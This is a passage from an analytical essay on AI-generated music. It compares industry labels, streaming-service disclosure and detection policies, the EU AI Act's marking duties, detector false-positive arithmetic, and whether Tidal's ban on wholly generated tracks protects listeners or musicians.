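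He and Sun found that most studies use short excerpts and measure people's immediate responses, so there is very little evidence about how attachment to a musician grows or ends. A direct test would have to follow listeners for months. It could give three groups a new song every week from the same generated singer, telling the first group at the start that the singer is generated, the second after six months, and the third only when the study is over. If the second group loses interest but the first is still listening, the problem is probably the deception and not the AI. If both lose interest compared with the third, people may not want a generated singer.

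The first group might never become attached to the singer. That would be a useful finding, but it would make the comparison harder to interpret. Researchers could also ask both groups whether they believe the credits on songs by other new artists. If the second group has become more suspicious than the first, the deception has reduced trust in musicians who had no part in it.

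## Labels, detection and bans

Listeners who no longer believe the credits on new songs need a way to check them, and streaming services now use three methods. With disclosure, the people who made or delivered a song state how they used AI. With detection, the service analyses the audio for traces that generators leave. With verification, the service checks whether an artist's profile belongs to a real person or band.

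Only disclosure can show who wrote what. B can state that B wrote the words and that the tune came from Suno, which nobody could work out from the sound, but listeners have to take B's word for it. Detection doesn't rely on anyone's honesty, but it tests the recording, not the song. A detector should pass a band's recording of a tune that Suno generated, even though nobody wrote the tune, and should flag a system's performance of a song that a songwriter wrote herself. Verification shows even less about authorship. A is a real person, so A could pass verification and still upload only the first result of every prompt.

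### The record industry's two labels

On 10 July 2026 IFPI, the RIAA and six other groups, including the Grammys and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, proposed a pair of voluntary labels for recordings. IFPI and RIAA's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program to Distinguish Generative AI* (2026) defines them as follows:

- AI-Generated: generative AI produced "the entirety or the primary portion of the creative elements" of the recording. The examples are an AI lead vocal, an AI performance of a key instrumental part, and music generated entirely from prompts.
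- AI-Assisted: people substantially created the recording and it "expresses human creativity", but generative AI supplied "some expressive elements". People must have "performed the lead vocal and primary instruments".

The labels don't yet cover lyrics, compositions, videos or cover art. This leads to odd results for the three musicians and two others who make songs in less common ways.

| Who made the song | Label | What the label leaves out |
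| --- | --- | --- |
| A, who typed one line | AI-Generated | Very little |
| B, who wrote lyrics and edited one of eighty versions | AI-Generated | B wrote the words and shaped the music |
| C, who wrote and sang the song and added generated strings | AI-Assisted | The AI supplied only the strings |
| A songwriter who plays every instrument but uses a synthetic voice | AI-Generated | She wrote the whole song |
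| A band that plays a song with a generated tune and lyrics | None | Nobody wrote the song |

The labels separate A from C, which is probably the difference most listeners care about. But B gets the same label as A, and so does a songwriter who wrote every note. The band gets no label, because people performed everything on the record. The labels are based on who performed the music, so listeners can't tell from them who its author is.

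C's label is also debatable. If the strings are central to the song, someone could call them a key instrumental part, which would give C the same label as A. Randy Travis's 2024 single is hard to label too, because it's unclear from the definitions whether a human performance in an AI-cloned voice counts as an AI lead vocal.

The simple division is defensible because people choosing a song won't read a paragraph about it. IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026) also quotes the heads of IFPI and the RIAA as expecting to offer more information later. An icon could link to a full written credit. Without that credit, B has little reason to be pleased with the scheme.

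By 13 July, no major streaming service had announced plans to adopt the labels, according to Hypebot's *New AI Labeling Standard for Music Draws Support — and Hesitation* (2026). Several services have since introduced their own rules.

### What the streaming services do

These were the main arrangements in early December 2026:

| Service | Where the information comes from | What happens to wholly generated tracks |
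| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple Music | Tags from labels and distributors | "Made With AI" labels, which Apple is introducing |
| YouTube Music | YouTube's own technology and its music partners | "Made with AI" label |
| Spotify | Artists' own credits, plus Spotify's review of profiles | No automatic label on the track; a badge on some profiles |
| Deezer | Deezer's detector | A tag, and no place in recommendations or editorial playlists |
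| Tidal | An outside detector and distributors' metadata | Removal or rejection from 9 December |

Apple relies mainly on disclosure, through its separate tags. According to MusicRadar, the track tag applies when AI generates a "material portion" of the recording. The tags were optional at first, but Apple told labels and distributors in an August email that they would have to use them (Complete Music Update, 2026). Apple's reason, quoted in Stereogum's *Apple Music Will Also Now Label AI-Generated Songs* (2026), was that these companies are "best positioned to know how their content was created". That is true of a label that paid for the studio, but much less so of a distributor that receives thousands of finished files a day from strangers.

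Apple's tags separate the song from the recording, unlike the industry's two labels. The band with a generated song would get a composition tag, since that tag covers AI-generated lyrics, according to MusicRadar. But if the composition tag also covers generated tunes, B and A again get the same tags.

YouTube combines disclosure with detection. The A.V. Club's *YouTube to start sticking labels on AI-generated music* reports that labels announced in October cover songs whose composition and vocals come from a generative model, and appear on both YouTube Music and the main site. For ordinary videos, YouTube has applied labels automatically since May when it detects realistic AI footage that the creator hasn't declared. Creators who disagree can usually change the label themselves, unless they used YouTube's own AI tools or the file contains data identifying it as fully generated. A similar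 rule for music would let musicians quickly correct a wrong label, but it would also let dishonest ones remove an accurate label just as easily.

Spotify labels AI personas separately from the use of AI in music. Artists can use its AI credits to describe how they used AI on a song. The AI Persona badge, which Spotify introduced in August, appears on the artist's profile. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) quotes a statement that the badge is "about the artist's public identity, not about how the music was made". Artists can declare an AI persona themselves, but Spotify also checks whether names, identities or pictures look AI-generated. Artists can appeal against the badge.

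Someone who uploads generated songs under their own name and photograph gets no badge from Spotify. A human band that invents its members and generates their portraits might get one, even if the band plays every note. This makes sense as a response to acts like Sienna Rose, though it seems perverse as a way of labelling AI music. Spotify explained in a statement quoted by Giella that listeners don't like a profile that "seems human, only to find out that the persona is AI-generated". Spotify uses the badge to address that complaint and leaves authorship to the credits.

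Spotify has also offered a "Verified by Spotify" mark since April. According to AI Musicpreneur, a newsletter for people who make music with AI, the mark is based on concert dates, social media accounts and genuine listening, and AI personas don't qualify. Spotify expects to verify more than 99 percent of the artists listeners actively search for. That is reassuring about artists people already know, but the figure leaves out artists they have never heard of and so don't search for. A newcomer with no concerts will lack the mark for the same reasons as an invented singer.

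In June 2025, Deezer became the first major service to detect and tag AI tracks, using a tool its researchers had worked on for two and a half years, according to Michigan Public. The researchers acknowledged that it could recognise songs only from certain generators. Deezer has also promised to let listeners hide tagged tracks from search by the end of 2026 (Boles, 2026, *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9*).

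Tidal has the strictest policy on AI music of the large services. Over the summer, under its *AI Policy*, it labelled wholly generated recordings, paid no royalties on them and let listeners block them in their settings. According to Houghton, Tidal will start deleting these recordings on 9 December and expects to finish by early 2027. It will also bar distributors from delivering them and reject any track whose metadata identifies it as made solely with AI. Tracks people made with some help from AI can stay. The detector comes from Ircam Amplify, the commercial arm of a French music research institute.

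Some smaller platforms had acted first. In January the music store Bandcamp banned music "generated wholly or in substantial part by AI" (*Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform*, Ars Technica, 2026). This rule is stricter than Tidal's, and someone has to decide what counts as a substantial part. The dance music store Beatport announced in August that it would ban fully AI-generated songs and tag AI-assisted ones. Traxsource, another dance music store, labels AI-assisted tracks and keeps them on sale. *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned* (Tate, 2026) reports that the major labels also asked in July for AI songs to be kept out of the charts.

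AI Musicpreneur reports that the distributors Believe and TuneCore apply a different kind of rule, blocking music from generators that lack licensing deals. This protects musicians whose work is in the training data, but it doesn't depend on who made the new song. A distributor could reject C's song for using strings from an unlicensed generator and accept A's song from a licensed one.

### What European law requires

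These are all private rules, which the companies can change. In the European Union, article 50 of the AI Act requires some disclosure, with one duty for the companies that develop generators and another for the people who use them.

Developers must add machine-readable marks to synthetic audio, images, video and text so that others can detect that AI produced them. The marks must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing, or that don't substantially change what the user puts in, are exempt.

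Users must disclose deep fakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The duty doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use. For evidently artistic or fictional works, users need only disclose that the work contains generated content, in a way that doesn't spoil people's enjoyment of it, so a line in the credits might be enough.

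Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. In May, EU lawmakers agreed that developers whose systems were already on the market by that date would have until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The marking duty should make detection easier, because a service that finds a mark doesn't have to guess from the sound. But the Act doesn't require a streaming service to look for marks in the songs it carries, or to show listeners a label. The deep fake duty probably covers an album that imitates Emily Portman's voice, since she is a real person. It is doubtful whether the duty covers an invented singer who resembles nobody, so it may not apply to some of the acts that listeners felt most cheated by.

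### One song, labelled here and unlabelled there

A writer for Music Business Worldwide heard a song in a British clothes shop, identified the act as Sunlashed and looked it up. Deezer had tagged it as AI-generated, but Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon Music had not.

A study by one of the three major record companies, leaked to *The Guardian*, suggests that unlabelled AI music is common on streaming services. *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) summarised the findings on 7 December. Generated tracks with millions of plays carried no AI label on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Deezer or Tidal. Some wholly generated releases, including music by the AI acts Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue, had a label on one service and none on another. The study rated Deezer the most consistent.

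The companies' replies reflect their different methods. Deezer said people can tamper with tracks to get them past its detector, and that a future update would probably catch these ones. YouTube updated the tracks the newspaper had pointed out. Apple said it was asking labels and distributors to review their tracks and add tags. Spotify said it labels AI personas only when listeners might take them for human, but profiles that did present AI acts as human still had no badge when the story came out. Tidal didn't reply.

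Record companies compete with AI music and are suing some of the firms that generate it, so this one had a motive to look for failures. Houghton's summary also doesn't give the number of tracks checked, so it can't show how often labels are missing. But anyone can easily confirm that a single release has a label on Deezer and none on Spotify, and YouTube's corrections suggest the complaints about its tracks were valid.

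Companies in the music industry want others to take responsibility for labelling AI music. Water & Music's *Who's responsible for labeling AI music?* calls the dispute a proxy war for control and value. Apple expects record labels and distributors to do the labelling. The Digital Media Association, which represents streaming companies including Apple, Amazon and Spotify, also wants the people who create and deliver music to supply accurate metadata. Suno supports transparency and says it is investing in watermarks, but it told Music Business Worldwide that AI developers alone shouldn't decide what listeners see.

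### How often a flag is wrong

Detectors miss some AI-generated tracks and wrongly flag some human ones. The share of flagged tracks that are human depends on both error rates and on how much of the music is AI-generated.

Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of AI tracks and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones. A service could run it on new uploads, 44 percent of which were AI-generated on Deezer in April, or on the music people play. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) repeats the figure for Apple Music, where AI tracks make up under 0.5 percent of what people play.

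| | 100,000 uploads, 44% AI | 100,000 plays, 0.5% AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, correctly flagged | 41,800 | 475 |
| Human, wrongly flagged | 560 | 995 |
| Human share of everything flagged | 1.3% | 68% |

Both columns use the same detector. A flag is nearly always right among uploads but wrong about two times in three among plays, because human music is played so much more that the 1 percent of it wrongly flagged exceeds the 95 percent of AI music correctly flagged. If AI music grew to 10 percent of plays, only about 9 percent of flagged plays would be of human music.

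The calculation for plays assumes the detector makes mistakes as often on popular songs as on obscure ones. One wrongly flagged hit could account for millions of plays, but there are few hits, so a service could have a person check any song with a large audience before labelling it.

The companies say their detectors do much better than this. Deezer says its detector is 99.8 percent accurate, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Music industry launches AI-generated content labels* (2026). If that rate applies to both AI and human tracks, human music would still make up 29 percent of flagged plays at Apple's share. Ircam Amplify claims to catch 99 percent of AI tracks and to flag fewer than 0.02 percent of human ones, which would reduce the figure to 4 percent or less. Boles points out that this is the supplier's own claim and has not been audited.

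Tidal's catalogue holds about 400 million tracks without an AI tag. If Tidal scanned them all with an error rate of even 0.02 percent, it would wrongly flag up to 80,000. It could avoid many of these mistakes by exempting recordings from before music generators existed, such as the 1980s songs by Twice a Man that SubmitHub's detector flagged. New electronic music would still be at risk, since the error rate for particular genres can be much higher than the average.

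### Why musicians want labels and fear them

Cyanite, a company that sells AI music detection, surveyed 266 musicians, producers and composers. About 83 percent wanted to know when a track used AI, but nearly 73 percent said they would be very concerned if their own music were mislabelled as AI-generated. Only 7.5 percent fully trusted other artists to disclose their use of AI honestly, and 48 percent didn't trust self-disclosure at all. Even so, the largest share, 45.5 percent, said the artist should be responsible for flagging AI use. Streaming services came second with 20.7 percent.

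Cyanite sells detection and presents these results as a reason to use it. The sample is also small and may not be typical of musicians. But the fear of mislabelling does little to help Cyanite sell detection, and the experiences of Zao and Papa Michigan show that the fear is reasonable.

The musicians also disagreed about what an AI song is. Some set the threshold at 20 percent AI, others as high as 75 percent, and one at "the moment it loses its soul". Apple's "material portion" is no more precise, so two honest musicians could use the same AI-generated drum loop and disagree about whether it counts. AI Musicpreneur raises this question about drum loops, AI mastering (the final adjustment of a recording's sound), and separating a recording into its parts.

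### Whether labels restore trust

The case for labels is that listeners can't trust names and credits unless they can tell which ones are accurate. Labelling rules can also turn something listeners only assumed into something the uploader has stated. If a service requires uploaders to declare AI, an uploader who used AI and leaves the box empty has made a false statement, and can no longer say that listeners merely assumed a person was playing.

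That works only if listeners can learn something from the absence of a label. If 44 of 100 new tracks are generated and half of those are disclosed and labelled, 22 of the 78 unlabelled tracks, or 28 percent, are still generated. Listeners who assume unlabelled tracks are human-made will be wrong about those 22, and they may be more confident than they were without labels. If the labels come instead from a detector that catches 95 percent of generated tracks and wrongly flags 1 percent of human-made ones, only about 4 percent of unlabelled tracks are generated.

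Detection therefore does far more than voluntary disclosure to help listeners trust that unlabelled music isn't wholly AI-generated. Detectors are of little use for AI-assisted music, where listeners still have to rely on what musicians tell them.

### Whether labels punish honesty

Musicians also have the most reason to keep quiet in this case. If C declares the generated strings, some listeners will imagine that AI did much more, and experiments suggest that C's reputation will suffer. Probably nobody will find out if C says nothing, so a scheme that depends on honesty will mostly label musicians who are conscientious enough to risk their reputations.

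The same problem arises with wholly generated music on Tidal. Tidal is certain to reject A's song if the distributor describes it accurately, but the detector might miss it if the distributor leaves the information out. If the detector catches 95 percent of generated songs, someone who uploads ten thousand without declaring them would get about 500 through. Boles expects distributors to face this choice about disclosure after 9 December.

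None of this is a good argument against disclosure itself. Restaurants that list allergens would also lose customers to restaurants that lied about them, and the usual answer is to penalise lying. Services could do the same by treating undeclared generated tracks more harshly than declared ones and suspending distributors that repeatedly send false metadata. A total ban makes this harder because it already gives declared tracks the harshest treatment available. For C, the remedy is a more specific credit, such as "strings generated with AI".

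### Whether a ban protects listeners

Tidal's music lead, Robert Andersen, defends the ban mainly on behalf of musicians, who he says should be able to upload a song "knowing it won't be buried under tracks no one asked for". Another reason is impersonation, as Tidal had already removed over 65,000 tracks that it suspected of using real artists' names.

Listeners benefit less from the ban. About 96 percent of the tagged tracks had no plays in three months, so hardly anyone will notice that they are gone. Boles argues that Tidal loses little by banning them for this reason, and that a service whose AI tracks had a real audience would find a ban much harder. The other 4 percent still amount to about a million tracks that people or bots played. Listeners who dislike AI music could already block it on Tidal, and the ban also removes it for those who don't mind it. But blocking doesn't help a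 new band competing for an editor's attention, and an editor could be fooled by a track that a tired listener would skip. The ban is therefore easier to defend as a way to help unknown musicians than as a way to restore listeners' trust.

The ban may also shut out people with a fair claim to have made something. Tidal's policy covers recordings that are "wholly generated", and all the sound in B's song came from Suno, so the song seems to fall under the ban. But Boles says the exemption covers tracks where a person "still writes, performs or produces", and B wrote the lyrics and edited the music. Tidal takes no action over generated compositions, so the band's recording of a song that nobody wrote can stay. As a test of authorship, the policy gets both cases wrong. Tidal could reply that it needs a rule a detector can apply to tens of thousands of tracks a day, and that it isn't testing authorship.

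B can still release the song elsewhere, so a ban by one fairly small service does limited harm. A ban by all the largest services and distributors would do more, because people who can't sing or afford a studio would lose most of their audience, as would the bulk uploaders.

Mistakes also do more harm under a ban, because a deleted song loses its listeners and income, while a wrongly labelled song stays available as the musician complains. Boles found no appeals process in the reports of Tidal's ban and wants a written one before the ban starts. Tidal's earlier policy let artists appeal against a wrong tag through a support form, and extending that to deletions would be an obvious step. MusicHub, a distributor that admits false detections are possible, gives artists seven days from the rejection notice to begin an appeal. Traxsource's *The AI policy and Labeling* calls detection "an imperfect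 science" and promises a rebuttal process, but the store hadn't settled how it would work when it published the policy.
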